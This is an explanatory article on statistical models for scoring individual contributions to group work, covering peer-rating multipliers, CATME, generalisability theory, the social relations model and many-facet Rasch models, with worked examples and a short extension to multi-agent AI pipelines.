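# Scoring individual contributions to shared work: rater models for student teams and AI agents

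## How group work is scored and what the scores are meant to measure

Peer rating is a common way to turn a team's single mark into separate marks for its members. The members score one another, usually in confidence, and the teacher uses those scores to move each person's mark above or below the team's. Psychometricians, who study psychological measurement, treat these scores as noisy measurements of each member's contribution, which the teacher could not observe. Individual contributions are now also hidden when several AI agents produce one output, since the user may see only the result.

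Suppose four students, Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev, write a report that earns 70 out of 100, and their teacher saw none of the work. This is normal. *Assessing contributions to group assignments* (Johnston and Miles, 2004) observes that much of a group project happens outside class, which is why teachers increasingly let the group members judge who did what. Giving all four students 70 is the simplest policy, but students object to it. *Peer Assessment of an Individual's Contribution to a Group Project* (Conway, Kember and colleagues) describes an optometry course whose students complained that equal marks often misrepresented individual effort.

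### The multiplier

The usual remedy is a multiplier:

individual mark = team mark × (member's average rating ÷ team's average rating)

*AI-Driven Contribution Evaluation and Conflict Resolution* (Slapek, Seyedebrahimi and Yang, 2025) found some version of this formula in ten of eleven widely used web tools for assessing group work.

Suppose the four students each rate the other three out of 10. Ana, Ben and Chloe agree exactly about everyone they rate. Dev sees the same differences between people as they do, but he is a harsh rater and gives everybody three points less.

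| Member rated | By Ana | By Ben | By Chloe | By Dev | Average | Multiplier | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | – | 8 | 8 | 5 | 7 | 1.12 | 78.4 |
| Ben | 8 | – | 8 | 5 | 7 | 1.12 | 78.4 |
| Chloe | 6 | 6 | – | 3 | 5 | 0.80 | 56.0 |
| Dev | 6 | 6 | 6 | – | 6 | 0.96 | 67.2 |

Had Dev rated like the others, the marks would have been 80, 80, 60 and 60. Their teammates think equally well of Chloe and Dev, yet Dev finishes eleven points ahead of her, only because he is the one student Dev doesn't rate. Johnston and Miles report the opposite case as an old argument for including self-ratings: without them, an unusually generous student penalises herself.

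Self-ratings fix the problem in the example if Dev rates himself as harshly as he rates everyone else. If he gives himself a 3 and the others rate themselves as their teammates rate them, Chloe and Dev both get 58.8. It is a big assumption that Dev would be this harsh on himself, since people have an obvious reason to rate themselves more generously.

The formula also leaves the teacher with choices that have little to do with measurement. Kaufman, Felder and Fuller (2000), in *Accounting for Individual Effort in Cooperative Learning Teams*, capped the multiplier at 1.10, so that nobody could profit much from having a very poor teammate, and they mention taking its square root as a way to give the ratings less weight. In Johnston and Miles's class of 61 the multiplier barely moved the typical mark, but the extremes lost 22 percentage points and gained 20. (They applied it to reports that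 students had written individually, and the students with high multipliers tended to have good reports already, so some people collected the same reward twice.)

### The main instruments

Kaufman and colleagues had students rate each other using nine terms from "excellent" to "no show", which a teaching assistant converted to numbers from 100 down to 0 in steps of 12.5. Verbal labels don't stop people from using a scale differently. In *Assessing Individual Contributions to Group Software Projects*, Gardner attached a description to every point of a five-point scale and still found "optimists" whose ratings averaged 4.8 or more and "pessimists" whose ratings averaged as little as 3.6. Some groups contained both, so it is hard to argue that the optimists simply had better teammates.

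Gardner gave each student 100 points to divide, so a harsh rater couldn't be harsh to everybody and a team couldn't inflate its marks by agreeing that everyone was outstanding. WebPA, an online tool, gets a similar effect from ordinary ratings by dividing each one by the total its rater gave. Edinburgh Napier University's *WebPA Calculations* (2017) explains that this step allows for students who award more or fewer marks overall.

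Rescaling corrects exactly for a harsh rater only if the rater lowers every score by the same percentage. Dev instead subtracts the same number of points from each score, so his ratings of 5, 5, 3 and 3 (including a 3 for himself) become shares of 31% and 19%, while his teammates' ratings give 29% and 21%. Rescaling therefore makes his ratings exaggerate the differences between team members. The resulting marks are about 82 for Ana and Ben and 58 for Chloe and Dev.

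Having each member divide points only among the others removes the temptation to reward oneself but causes a different error. Duzhin (2019), in *Learning in teams*, gives the example of three students who did 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 of the work. If all three report this truthfully, the method returns 4/9, 5/18 and 5/18. The strongest member's score is too low because the points that member gives out all go to the two weaker ones. This seems to matter little in practice. Duzhin and Lee (2024), in *Toward Valid and Reliable Assessment of Individual Contributions to Teamwork*, estimate from 1,201 students in 220 groups that the method misgrades about 1% of them.

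The instrument with the most research behind it is probably the Comprehensive Assessment of Team Member Effectiveness (CATME). In the paper of the same name, Ohland, Loughry and colleagues (2012) describe a short version with five scales: contributing to the work, interacting with teammates, helping to keep the project on course, expecting quality (believing that the team can and should do good work), and having the skills the job needs. Each scale runs from 1 to 5, with descriptions of typical behaviour at 1, 3 and 5. The software divides a member's score by the team average and offers the teacher the ratio as a grade adjustment. By 2012, more than 2,600 teachers at over 575 universities were using it.

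### Four things a score can stand for

A multiplier of 0.80 means that Chloe's teammates rated her below the team average, but they could have been rating at least four different things. *Effort* is the time, work and care she put in. *Ability* is what she was capable of. *Contribution* is the difference she made to the report, which has to be measured against a stated comparison, such as the report her three teammates would have produced without her. A *fair share of the credit* is what she deserves, which is a moral judgement and may draw on effort, ability and contribution. Chloe could rank high on any one of these and low on another.

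| Pair | A case where they differ |
|---|---|
| Effort and contribution | Chloe works for three weeks on a chapter that the team then cuts. |
| Effort and ability | A beginner needs four evenings for an analysis that Ana could do in an hour. |
| Ability and contribution | The best writer spends the project formatting references, which anyone could have done. |
| Effort and credit | Ben deletes the shared data by carelessness and spends a weekend rebuilding it. |
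| Ability and credit | The strongest statistician in the team never turns up. |
| Contribution and credit | Ana and Dev each spot the same fatal error on their own. Without either one the report would have been just as good, yet both deserve credit for the catch. |

Johnston and Miles describe a continuing debate among teachers over whether a student should get a higher mark than the rest of the group merely for trying harder, given that universities normally grade the product and not the hours spent on it. Gardner says that students don't get extra marks for spending 50 hours on a program that doesn't work, but that effort still counts in a team project because teamwork is part of what the project is supposed to teach.

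Most of the instruments don't make clear what their scores measure. The longer CATME questionnaire puts "Did a fair share of the team's work", "Kept trying when faced with difficult situations" and "Made important contributions to the team's final product" under one heading, and has separate items on skill. Its five scores could in principle separate some of these qualities, but in a sample of 358 students Ohland and colleagues found correlations of 0.65 to 0.82 between the scales. Some of that correlation is surely real, since skilled people tend to contribute more, but some is probably a halo effect, in which a general impression of someone influences ratings of separate qualities. Gardner instead asked students to divide points by "credit", a word he chose because its meaning was flexible.

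Telling raters what to rate may not be enough to make them rate only that. Kaufman and colleagues told students to judge how responsibly their teammates had behaved and to disregard both academic ability and share of the work. The ratings still correlated with test grades, at 0.54 in one course and 0.32 in the next. Either the better students were also more responsible, or the raters were partly rating ability, and we can't tell which from the correlations alone.

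A laboratory task separates these quantities more cleanly. *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions* (Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues) used a fictional game in which two contestants try to lift a box. The force each contestant produces is their strength (the most force they could exert) multiplied by their effort (the fraction of it they use). When two contestants produced equal force, people gave more credit to the weaker one, who had tried harder. Three language models from the GPT-4 generation gave both about the same credit. *Actual or counterfactual?* (Bigelow, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to ten models and again found that they relied mostly on force. They differed from people mainly when the team had failed. *People reward others based on their willingness to exert effort* (Xiang, Landy and colleagues) found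 that people also consider effort when they award bonuses.

So a student who divides points by "credit" may well be reporting effort. The analogy is loose, because participants in the game could see each contestant's effort on the screen, while real teammates have to guess at it. Force is also not exactly the same as contribution, because if one contestant applied enough force to lift the box alone, the other's force made no difference to the result.

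### A rating as a noisy measurement

Most of the statistical work on ratings starts from one equation:

rating = level of the person rated + rater's tendency + remainder

Dev's score of 5 for Ana is the sum of her level of 8, his tendency of −3, and a remainder of zero. Real remainders are rarely zero. They reflect whatever is particular to that pair on that day, such as a quarrel, a meeting that only one of them attended, or a mistake in writing down the score.

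Each of the three terms can account for much of the variation in scores. Ohland and colleagues had 73 students rate their teammates. On the short CATME scale for contributing to the team's work, differences between the people rated accounted for 37% of the variation, differences between raters for 31%, and the remainder for 32%. On the scale for "expecting quality", differences between the people rated accounted for only 9%, and differences between raters for 60%.

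The equation assumes that all the raters are rating the same quality. If Ben rates effort and Dev rates ability, Chloe's estimated "level" is a blend of the two that neither of them meant. The equation also assumes that raters report honestly, which is doubtful when the ratings decide their own marks. Finally, it assumes that the remainders are independent from one rater to the next, which is what makes averaging work. With three raters and independent remainders, the average has a third of the error variance of a single rating. If the remainders correlate at 0.5, perhaps because everyone heard the same story about Chloe missing a deadline, the average has two thirds of that variance, and adding more raters who heard the story would never bring it below half.

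Three terms describe what can go wrong with the result. *Reliability* is how far the scores would come out the same with other raters or on another occasion. In one of Ohland and colleagues' studies, students' overall CATME scores from two points in the same semester correlated at 0.44, though some of the students may really have changed in between. *Validity* is how far the scores measure what they are said to measure. A team that rated its members by their previous grades could agree perfectly and be wrong about who wrote the report. Layton and Ohland (2001), in *Peer Ratings Revisited*, were frank about this. They had added a list of concrete teamwork behaviours to their form, a change that can make ratings more consistent, and they said they still could not be certain that they were measuring individual contributions. (Usage varies. Duzhin and Lee call point division "valid but not reliable"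 because its output can differ from the grade a student deserves, which in the terms used here is a complaint about validity.)

*Identifiability* is a different kind of limit. A quantity is identifiable if enough data of the same kind would determine its value. If the level of everyone in Ana's team were one point higher and every rater's tendency were one point lower, all twelve ratings would stay the same. The ratings therefore can't distinguish a strong team of harsh raters from a weak team of lenient ones, however many forms the students fill in. Dividing by the team average hides this problem because it makes the multipliers average 1 in every team, so a 1.12 in one team can't be compared with a 1.12 in another.

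Differences *within* the team are identifiable under the equation, since twelve ratings have to determine only seven free quantities. However, comparing the average rating each student gives would make Chloe look more lenient than Ana (7.3 against 6.7), when the averages differ only because Chloe doesn't rate herself. Formal rater models correct for this, but they cannot correct a misjudgement that all of Chloe's teammates share, because the equation counts it as part of her level.

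### A planner, a coder and a checker

An agent pipeline is a system in which several AI agents, each with a role, pass work to one another and produce one output. For example, a user might ask a simple pipeline of three agents for a program that merges two customer lists and removes the duplicates. The planner breaks the request into steps, the coder writes the program, and the checker runs it on test cases and either approves it or sends it back with comments. The user receives the finished program but, like the teacher, doesn't see the work that produced it.

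The four quantities don't all apply equally well to AI agents. The nearest thing to effort is probably the number of tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes) or the amount of computation that an agent uses. Both are easy to count, but neither is a good measure of what the user got. The coder may use 40,000 tokens on a function that the final program doesn't contain, while the checker uses 600 to find that two customers with the same name are not duplicates. Teachers have reasons to reward students' effort whatever it produces: it is fair to the students, it discourages free riding, and making an effort is part of what they are there to learn. For an agent, tokens are mostly an expense. Whoever runs the pipeline wants to know which agent to keep, replace or repair, and that depends on each agent's contribution. Ability matters when choosing a model for some other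 job, and fair shares might matter if the agents belonged to different firms that had to split a fee.

Measuring an agent's contribution still requires choosing what to compare the full pipeline with. "Without the checker" could mean that the coder's first draft goes straight to the user, or that a cheaper model does the checking, and the two will generally give different answers. Individual contributions also don't have to add up to the team's total. Suppose the pipeline solves 80 out of 100 test tasks, but only 70 when the first draft goes straight to the user, and none without the coder. The checker's contribution is then 10 tasks and the coder's is 80. Together that makes 90, more than the 80 tasks the pipeline solved, and it doesn't yet include the planner's contribution.

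## How rater models separate the person rated from the rater

On its own, Dev's score of 5 for Ana could be an average score from a fair rater or a good score from a harsh one. But Dev also rated Ben and Chloe, who rated Ana too, and this overlap makes it possible to separate how harsh a rater is from how strong the person rated is. Generalisability theory uses the overlap to estimate how much a set of scores depends on the choice of raters. The social relations model adapts the idea to groups whose members rate one another, and the many-facet Rasch model estimates each person's level, adjusted for how harsh their raters were.

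### Generalisability theory

Generalisability theory, or G theory, divides the variance of scores among its sources. In the simplest plan, every rater rates every person once, which makes persons and raters *crossed*. The variance of a single rating is then the sum of three *variance components*: P for differences between the persons' levels, R for differences between the raters' tendencies, and E for the remainders. An analysis of variance estimates all three. For example, if the raters' averages differ by more than the remainders alone would produce, the excess is evidence of R.

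With k raters, the reliability of a person's average score is

crossed plan: P ÷ (P + E/k)

R doesn't appear because a harsh rater lowers everyone's average by the same amount. In a *nested* plan each person has a separate set of k raters, and somebody can do badly just by drawing harsh ones:

nested plan: P ÷ (P + (R + E)/k)

Suppose P, R and E make up 40%, 30% and 30% of the variance, close to what Ohland and colleagues found for the CATME scale on contributing to the team's work. With three raters, reliability is 0.80 in the crossed plan and 0.67 in the nested plan. The nested plan would need six raters to reach 0.80.

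The second formula also applies to a crossed plan if the teacher compares scores with a fixed pass mark, since a harsh panel fails people whom a lenient panel would pass. Brennan, in *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*, calls the coefficient for comparing people with each other a generalisability coefficient, and the one for comparing them with a fixed standard an index of dependability.

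Plans with more sources of variation work the same way. Brennan imagines an investigator who measures writing ability by having raters mark essays on several prompts, and who starts with these estimates for a single essay and a single rater:

| Source of variance | Component |
|---|---|
| Persons | 0.25 |
| Prompts (some are harder) | 0.06 |
| Raters (some are harsher) | 0.02 |
| Person and prompt (people do better on some prompts than others) | 0.15 |
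| Person and rater (raters disagree about who is better) | 0.04 |
| Prompt and rater | 0.00 |
| Everything else | 0.12 |

The investigator predicts the reliability of a new plan by dividing each component by the number of conditions it averages over. With three prompts and two raters who mark everything, the error in comparing people is 0.15/3 + 0.04/2 + 0.12/6 = 0.09, so the generalisability coefficient is 0.25/0.34, or 0.74. The index of dependability, which also counts differences in prompt difficulty and rater severity as error, is 0.68. Giving each prompt its own pair of raters raises the generalisability coefficient to 0.76, because the raters' quirks average out over six raters instead of two.

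Brennan's components also show that reliability depends on what the scores are for. A student team usually works on one project, which is like writing on one prompt. If the teacher wants to know how good a team member Chloe is in general, the 0.15 for person and prompt counts as error. Adding raters doesn't reduce that error, so reliability can't exceed 0.25/0.40, or 0.63. If the teacher only wants to know what Chloe did on this project, the 0.15 is part of what she wants to measure, and three raters give a reliability of 0.88. Anyone who quotes "the reliability of peer ratings" should therefore say which of these they mean.

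When teammates rate each other, the raters are also the people being rated, and either nobody rates themselves or the teacher ignores the self-ratings. This fits neither the crossed nor the nested design. Standard G theory also treats raters and the people they rate as separate samples with unrelated effects. That assumption is doubtful here, since a conscientious student might both do more work and rate teammates more harshly.

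### The social relations model

The psychologists Kenny and La Voie developed the social relations model in the late 1970s for data in which people judge or interact with one another. For a rating that member j gives member i, it reads

yⱼᵢ = m + tᵢ + rⱼ + eⱼᵢ

Here m is the team's average, tᵢ is i's *target effect* (how far i's level is above or below that average), rⱼ is j's *rater effect* (positive if j is lenient), and eⱼᵢ is the remainder, which includes j's particular opinion of i.

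So far, this is the G theory equation with its terms renamed. The model adds two correlations. A person's target effect may correlate with their own rater effect, and Ana's remainder for Ben may correlate with Ben's remainder for Ana. *Methods and Software for the Multilevel Social Relations Model* (Koster, Leckie and colleagues, 2019) includes both correlations in its version of the model.

Koster and colleagues illustrate both with 33 employees of a technology firm who named the colleagues they went to for advice. People differed much more in how often colleagues named them than in how many colleagues they named (the variances were 1.03 and 0.33). The correlation between the two tendencies was weak and uncertain, at 0.34, but the remainders within a pair correlated at 0.73, so when one employee turned to another in particular, the other usually did the same. In a student team, a positive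 correlation of this second kind could come from friends who do each other favours or from people who worked closely together and saw more of each other's work, and the model can't separate these two explanations.

The model also shows exactly how much damage severity does to a simple average. In a complete round robin of n members, i receives n − 1 ratings, one from everybody else. Their average is

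Mᵢ = m + tᵢ + (sum of everyone else's rater effects)/(n − 1) + average remainder

Let S be the sum of *all* the rater effects in the team, i's included. Everyone else's effects then add up to S − rᵢ, so

Mᵢ = [m + S/(n − 1)] + tᵢ − rᵢ/(n − 1) + average remainder

The part in square brackets is the same for every member, so severity distorts comparisons within the team only through each member's *own* leniency, divided by n − 1. Dev rates three points below his teammates, which puts his average one point too high relative to theirs in a team of four. In a team of seven, it would be half a point too high. Dev and Chloe have the same level in the example, so their averages of 6 and 5 differ only by this one point.

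This puts a round robin between the two plans of G theory. If the effects are uncorrelated, the reliability of comparisons within a team is

P ÷ (P + R/(n − 1)² + E/(n − 1))

which with the earlier percentages is 0.75 for a team of four, against 0.80 for three crossed raters and 0.67 for three nested ones.

Removing the last of the distortion takes only a little algebra. Set the rater effects and the target effects to average zero, and let Gᵢ be the average rating that i *gives*. Apart from the remainders, Mᵢ = m + tᵢ − rᵢ/(n − 1) and Gᵢ = m + rᵢ − tᵢ/(n − 1). These are two equations in two unknowns, and the solution for the target effect is

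tᵢ = [(n − 1)² Mᵢ + (n − 1) Gᵢ] ÷ [n(n − 2)] − m(n − 1)/(n − 2)

For a team of four, this is 9/8 of the average received, plus 3/8 of the average given, minus 3/2 of the team's average. Ana received 7 and gave 6.67 on average, and the team's average is 6.25, so her target effect is 7.875 + 2.5 − 9.375 = 1. Ben's is also 1. Chloe's and Dev's are both −1, which restores the tie that Dev's harshness had hidden.

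The ratings Ana gives affect her own score because they carry information about her leniency. Kenny's *Mathematics of the SRM* has a six-person example in which members C and D both give ratings that average 4.0, but their estimated rater effects are −0.167 and −0.208. Members don't rate themselves, and C receives slightly higher ratings than D, so C rated a slightly weaker group than D did. C must therefore have been a little more lenient to reach the same average.

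The formula has n − 2 in the denominator, so it fails for a pair. If Ana and Ben rate only each other, we can't tell from their two ratings whether a high score reflects a good partner or a generous rater. Three members are enough to estimate the effects, but six ratings minus five free quantities leave only one number, which isn't enough to estimate both the size of the remainders and their correlation within pairs. Kenny therefore requires groups of at least four.

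Estimated effects also vary more than the true ones, because each estimate contains some of the remainders. In Kenny's example the six estimated rater effects have a variance of 1.772, and a correction brings this down to 1.306. Analysing the same data four members at a time would give 2.112 before the correction and 1.306 after it. A teacher who looks at the gaps between members of a small team is therefore likely to overestimate how different they really are. (The corrected variance can even come out negative, and analysts then usually treat it as zero.)

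### The many-facet Rasch model

Both models so far treat ratings as quantities to add and average. Peer-rating forms usually offer a few ordered categories, and the step from "poor" to "fair" may not be the same size as the step from "good" to "excellent". The many-facet Rasch model instead predicts the probability of each category. A *facet* is anything that systematically affects the rating, such as the person, the rater or the criterion. In the version that Thomas Eckes sets out in the Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), the equation is

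ln(Pₖ ÷ Pₖ₋₁) = θₙ − αⱼ − βᵢ − τₖ

The left side is the logarithm of the odds that the rater picks category k over the category just below it. On the right,

- θₙ is the level of person n,
- αⱼ is the severity of rater j, so a harsher rater makes the higher category less likely,
- βᵢ is the difficulty of criterion i, since "helps teammates" may earn high scores more easily than "finds errors in the plan",
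- τₖ is the *threshold* of category k, the extra difficulty of getting k rather than k − 1.

All four are measured on the same scale, in *logits*. If the right side is 0, the two neighbouring categories are equally likely. If it is 1, the higher category is about 2.7 times as likely as the lower.

Suppose a form has the categories 0, 1 and 2, thresholds at −1 and 1, and a criterion of difficulty 0. An average rater (severity 0) rating a person at level 1 picks the three categories with probabilities of 6%, 47% and 47%, so the expected rating is 1.40. For a rater who is one logit harsher, the probabilities are 21%, 58% and 21%, and the expected rating is 1.00. For a person at level 4, who gets a 2 from nearly every rater, the same extra severity lowers the expected rating by less than 0.1. Severity lowers expected ratings more for people in the middle of the scale than for those near its ends,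 so neither subtracting a constant nor rescaling by a percentage can reproduce its effect.

The program starts from rough estimates, calculates the total score they predict for each person, rater and criterion, and adjusts the estimates until the predicted totals match the observed ones. The zero point is a convention. Eckes sets the average severity and the average difficulty to zero and makes the thresholds sum to zero. The calculation omits missing ratings.

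The method gives an infinite estimate for anyone who gets the top category from every rater on every criterion, because the fit keeps improving as the program raises that person's level. Linacre (2013), in *Disconnected Subsets, Guttman Patterns and Data Connectivity*, notes that in practice programs report a large finite number instead. This is a nuisance for team ratings, since straight fives are probably common with three teammates and a five-point form. Linacre also describes a subtler case from Olympic ice skating, which took him ten years to notice. Every judge gave the five best performances 58 or 59 on a scale of 60, and no other performance got more than 58 from anyone. The data showed that the top five were better, but not by how much.

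In Eckes's own data, 18 raters used three criteria to score essays from a test of German as a foreign language. Despite extensive training to make them agree, the raters' severities ranged over 4.64 logits, about a third of the range of the writers' levels. Raw averages can hide such differences when raters mark essays of different quality. Rater 14 and Rater 10 gave similar average scores, 3.45 and 3.48, but Rater 14 had better essays to mark. The model estimates that Rater 14 was 2.85 logits more severe, and that on essays of average quality the two would have averaged 3.15 and 3.94. A similar calculation gives each writer a *fair score*, the score a rater of average severity would have given.

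The model corrects for a rater's severity but not for inconsistency, which analysts detect with *fit statistics*. For each rating, the analyst calculates a residual by subtracting the expected rating from the actual one and dividing by the standard deviation that the model predicts. In the three-category example, if the average rater gives the person at level 1 a rating of 0, the residual is (0 − 1.40)/0.61 = −2.3. The *outfit* statistic is the mean of a rater's squared residuals. *Infit* is a weighted version that isolated unexpected ratings affect less. Both should be near 1. Linacre's rule of thumb accepts values from 0.5 to 1.5, and some analysts prefer 0.7 to 1.3.

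A misfitting rater scores erratically, giving low scores to people whom everyone else rates highly and high scores to people whom everyone else rates low. In Eckes's data, Rater 15 had an infit of 1.39, which means the rater's scores varied about 39% more around the model's predictions than expected. An infit well below 1 means the ratings are too predictable. The rater may be avoiding the extreme categories, giving each person the same score on every criterion based on a general impression (a halo effect), or copying a colleague.

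These statistics would be hard to use on a team of four. Each of Eckes's raters supplied between 57 and 204 ratings, while a student who rates three teammates on five criteria supplies 15. The standard error of a severity estimate based on 60 ratings was 0.30 logits, so with 15 ratings it would be roughly twice that. The fit statistics would be similarly noisy.

### When to use which

Niu, Bradley and colleagues, in *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments*, group generalisability coefficients with the classical methods and prefer the Rasch model to all of them. They argue that classical methods treat the rating categories as equally spaced, and that these methods describe the agreement between raters without correcting anybody's score. The second point is fair for individual scores, but it slightly understates what G theory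 can do. G theory measures how much raters differ in severity and predicts what a teacher would gain from more raters or more projects, which is usually what the teacher needs to know before any ratings exist. The Rasch model is more useful afterwards, when the teacher has scores to correct and raters to check, provided that it fits the data reasonably well.

For a single team that returns all its forms, the choice of model probably matters less than this debate suggests, because most of the severity cancels. Models help more when forms are missing. If Ben doesn't return his form, Ana's average in the example falls from 7 to 6.5, because she loses one of her two normal raters and keeps Dev, the harsh one. Ben's average stays at 7. A model that allows for Dev's severity would still give them equal scores.

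### Why separate teams can't be compared

When a class has many teams and students rate only their own teammates, as they usually do, no rater model can tell a strong team from one whose members rate leniently.

Suppose we add any number c to both the level and the severity of every member of one team. In the data, the rater and the person rated are always on the same team. So in the log odds θₙ − αⱼ − βᵢ − τₖ, θₙ and αⱼ both rise by c for ratings within that team, and neither changes for ratings in other teams. The difference θₙ − αⱼ therefore stays the same, as do the criterion difficulties and thresholds, so every category of every rating keeps its probability. Because the old and new values give all possible data the same probability, we can't use data to choose between them, however many forms the students fill in.

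This example uses made-up values, in logits, for Ana's team and a second team of four. Story 2 subtracts 1 from every level and severity in the second team.

| Member | Level, story 1 | Severity, story 1 | Level, story 2 | Severity, story 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1.0 | −0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Ben | 1.0 | −0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Chloe | −1.0 | −0.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Dev | −1.0 | 1.5 | −1.0 | 1.5 |
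| Eva | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Finn | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.0 | −1.5 |
| Gita | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| Hugo | 0.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

When Hugo rates Eva, level minus severity is 2.0 − 0.0 = 2.0 in story 1 and 1.0 − (−1.0) = 2.0 in story 2. When Eva rates Finn, it is 0.5 in both stories, and each of the team's other ten ratings also gives the same difference in both. In story 1, the two teams are equally strict, the second is one logit stronger, and Eva is the best of the eight students. In story 2, the teams are equally strong, the second is more lenient, and Eva is tied with Ana and Ben. Subtracting 2 instead of 1 from the second team's levels and severities would put Eva behind them.

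Each team has its own free constant. Requiring severities to average zero over the whole class fixes only one of these constants, so in a class of 50 teams the ratings leave 49 undetermined. The same problem occurs in the social relations model, where adding c to the levels and subtracting it from the leniencies leaves the predicted ratings unchanged.

When teams are unconnected, differences *within* a team are still meaningful and the fit statistics look normal, so the problem is easy to miss. In *Subset connectedness*, part of Winsteps' manual for the Rasch program Facets, Linacre warns that the output for unconnected groups is one of infinitely many equally good solutions. In the manual's example, student 1 is 2.34 logits more able than student 2, who belongs to the same group. Student 1 also appears to be 0.54 logits more able than student 11, who belongs to another group, but that difference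 is meaningless. The same problem arises whenever one facet is nested in another, for example if each candidate answers only one essay question or each AI agent always has the same role.

A few ratings that link teams can put all students on one scale, which more ratings within teams can't do. *Judging Plans and Facets* (Linacre, 1997) starts from a complete plan in which 12 judges mark three essays by each of 32 people, for a total of 1,152 ratings. Marking each essay once, which takes 96 ratings, is enough to put everyone on one scale if the organiser spreads each person's essays over different judges. The estimates are less precise but still comparable. A class of 32 students in eight teams of four, who rate only their teammates, also produces 96 ratings per criterion, but these form eight separate sets with no ratings linking them.

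### Ways to connect them

The most direct remedy is to have everyone rate some common *anchor work*. The Council of Europe's chapter describes a small plan in which nine examinees have one rater each and all four raters mark the tenth, which is enough to connect everybody. In the German test, one rater connected the other 17 by marking two essays from each of their piles. Without this rater, those 17 would have split into three groups that nobody could compare with one another.

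For peer ratings, the anchor might be a written description of a fictional team member, but a single description gives an imprecise estimate of leniency. With the percentages used earlier, the average leniency of a team of four has a variance of 0.30/4 = 0.075 across teams. Estimating it from four ratings of one description gives an error variance of 0.075 too, so the error is as large as the differences the teacher wants to remove. Three descriptions reduce the error variance to 0.025. A more serious problem is that the correction is valid only if students are as strict with their teammates as with strangers on paper. If Ana's team has agreed to be nice to each other, its members may still rate the fictional student harshly, and the correction would then increase the error.

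Mixing the teams avoids that problem, because students rate only real teammates. Suppose that Ana and Ben do a second project with Eva and Finn. The teacher can allow everyone's level to differ between the two projects, as contributions surely do, and the teams are still connected as long as each student's *severity* stays the same. Adding c to the severities in Ana's first team now requires the same change in her second team, which includes Eva, and therefore in Eva's first team, so the two original teams can no longer move separately. A single student who has worked in both is enough in principle, but a link through one person includes all of that person's remainders, and Ana's severity may well change once she learns how her teammates rated her.

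Once the ratings have been collected, the only remaining option is to make assumptions. *Group anchoring* sets the average level of every team to the same value and lets the members vary around it. Winsteps' *Nested facet designs* suggests this for candidates who each answer one of several essay questions, on the ground that random assignment makes the groups equivalent. This is reasonable for groups of several hundred. It is a poor approximation for teams of four, even if the teacher assigns students at random, because the difference between two random teams' average levels has a standard deviation about 70% as large as that of individual students' levels. If students choose their own teams, there is no reason to expect equal averages.

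Linacre mentions the opposite assumption as an alternative: equal average severity, perhaps because all the raters had the same training. All of the difference between the teams' ratings then counts as a difference in level. In the table, group anchoring gives story 2 and equal severity gives story 1. The Facets manual suggests trying more than one approach to see which makes the most sense, which is good advice but amounts to admitting that the choice comes from outside the data. (The multiplier makes the first assumption silently, since it averages 1 in every team. It then brings differences between teams back in through the team mark.)

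Some models seem to manage without either assumption, but they use population variances to divide a team's high average between level and leniency. *A Dyadic IRT Model* (Gin, Sim and colleagues, 2019) treats people's levels and tendencies as random draws from one population, which lets an analyst estimate the variance components from many separate round robins. The program can also report a level for each student on a common scale. For example, a four-person team's twelve ratings might average one point above the rest of the class. With the earlier percentages and uncorrelated effects, the variance is 0.40/4 = 0.10 for the team's average level, 0.075 for its average leniency and 0.025 for the average of its twelve remainders. The model therefore attributes half of the extra point to higher levels, three eighths to leniency and one eighth to chance. This split is sensible if the teams are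 random, but it would be the same for a team of excellent students and for four friends who had agreed to rate one another highly.

### Newer models of peer grades

Gin and colleagues mainly aimed to combine the social relations model with a Rasch-type model for ordered categories. In their equation, a rating depends on the rater, the person rated, the difficulty of each step on the form, and a term for the particular pair. Separating the pair term from random error requires several questions about the same person. If Ana has a special regard for Ben, for example, she should rate him higher on all of them. A teacher could use this to find pairs who rate each other unusually highly, but not to determine whether they deserve those ratings.

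Mignemi, Chen and Moustaki (2024), in *Unfolding the Network of Peer Grades*, model a slightly different situation, in which students grade one another's individual work. Each student has four traits: average performance, consistency of performance, bias as a grader and reliability as a grader. The models above don't include the last trait because they treat all raters as equally noisy. The four traits may correlate, so how well a student does the coursework can help to estimate how well they grade.

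Mignemi and colleagues tested this on 212 biology students who had completed at least three of four assignments. About five randomly assigned students graded each piece of work. Allowing performance and grading to correlate modestly improved the prediction of left-out grades, by 18 points on a log scale with a standard error of 8.5. The gain over an older model by Piech and colleagues, in which a grader's precision depends directly on the grader's own performance, was ten times as large. In a second class of 108 economics students with one assignment, letting some graders be noisier than others had a very large effect, but allowing the correlations made no real difference.

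Better students were not clearly more reliable graders in either class. In the biology class, lenient graders were more consistent, with a correlation of 0.74. This may be partly a ceiling effect, because the average grade was 5.4 out of 7 and generous graders had little room to vary their grades.

Randomly assigning graders across a whole class also links their ratings, so this type of model can compare students who never graded each other. Ratings within fixed teams lack these links between teams. Graders also have the essay in front of them, whereas teammates often have to guess what the others did.

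### Errors that all the raters share

Suppose all three of Chloe's teammates underrate her by one logit because she works at night and they only see her sitting silently in meetings. If her true level is 0, their ratings have exactly the same probabilities as accurate ratings of somebody at level −1, so the models can't distinguish the two cases. The remedies for unconnected teams don't help, because anchor work shows only how strict the teammates are in general, and new teammates would see the same silence in meetings.

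An error of this kind makes the ratings look *more* reliable, because in G theory it is part of P, the variance between persons. If P is 40% of the variance as before, but a quarter of it comes from shared misjudgements unrelated to people's true levels, three crossed raters still have a reliability of 0.80, but only 60% of the variance in their average scores reflects real differences. With unlimited raters, reliability would be perfect, but only 75% of the variance would reflect real differences. Niu and colleagues make the same point about agreement statistics, and it could apply especially to AI raters that learned from similar data.

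Raters 13 and 16 were the two harshest of the 18 who marked the German essays. They gave the same score to 60% of the 20 essays they both marked, and their scores correlated at 0.84. If the organisers had hired only these two, they would have seen strong agreement. They would have seen no sign of harshness, because the model sets the raters' average severity to zero whatever it really is.

Bias against a group works in the same way. The Council of Europe's chapter describes an extension of the Rasch model with a term for how each rater treats men and women. This term would show that Dev marks women down more than the other raters do. If every rater marked women down by the same amount, the model would estimate lower levels for women.

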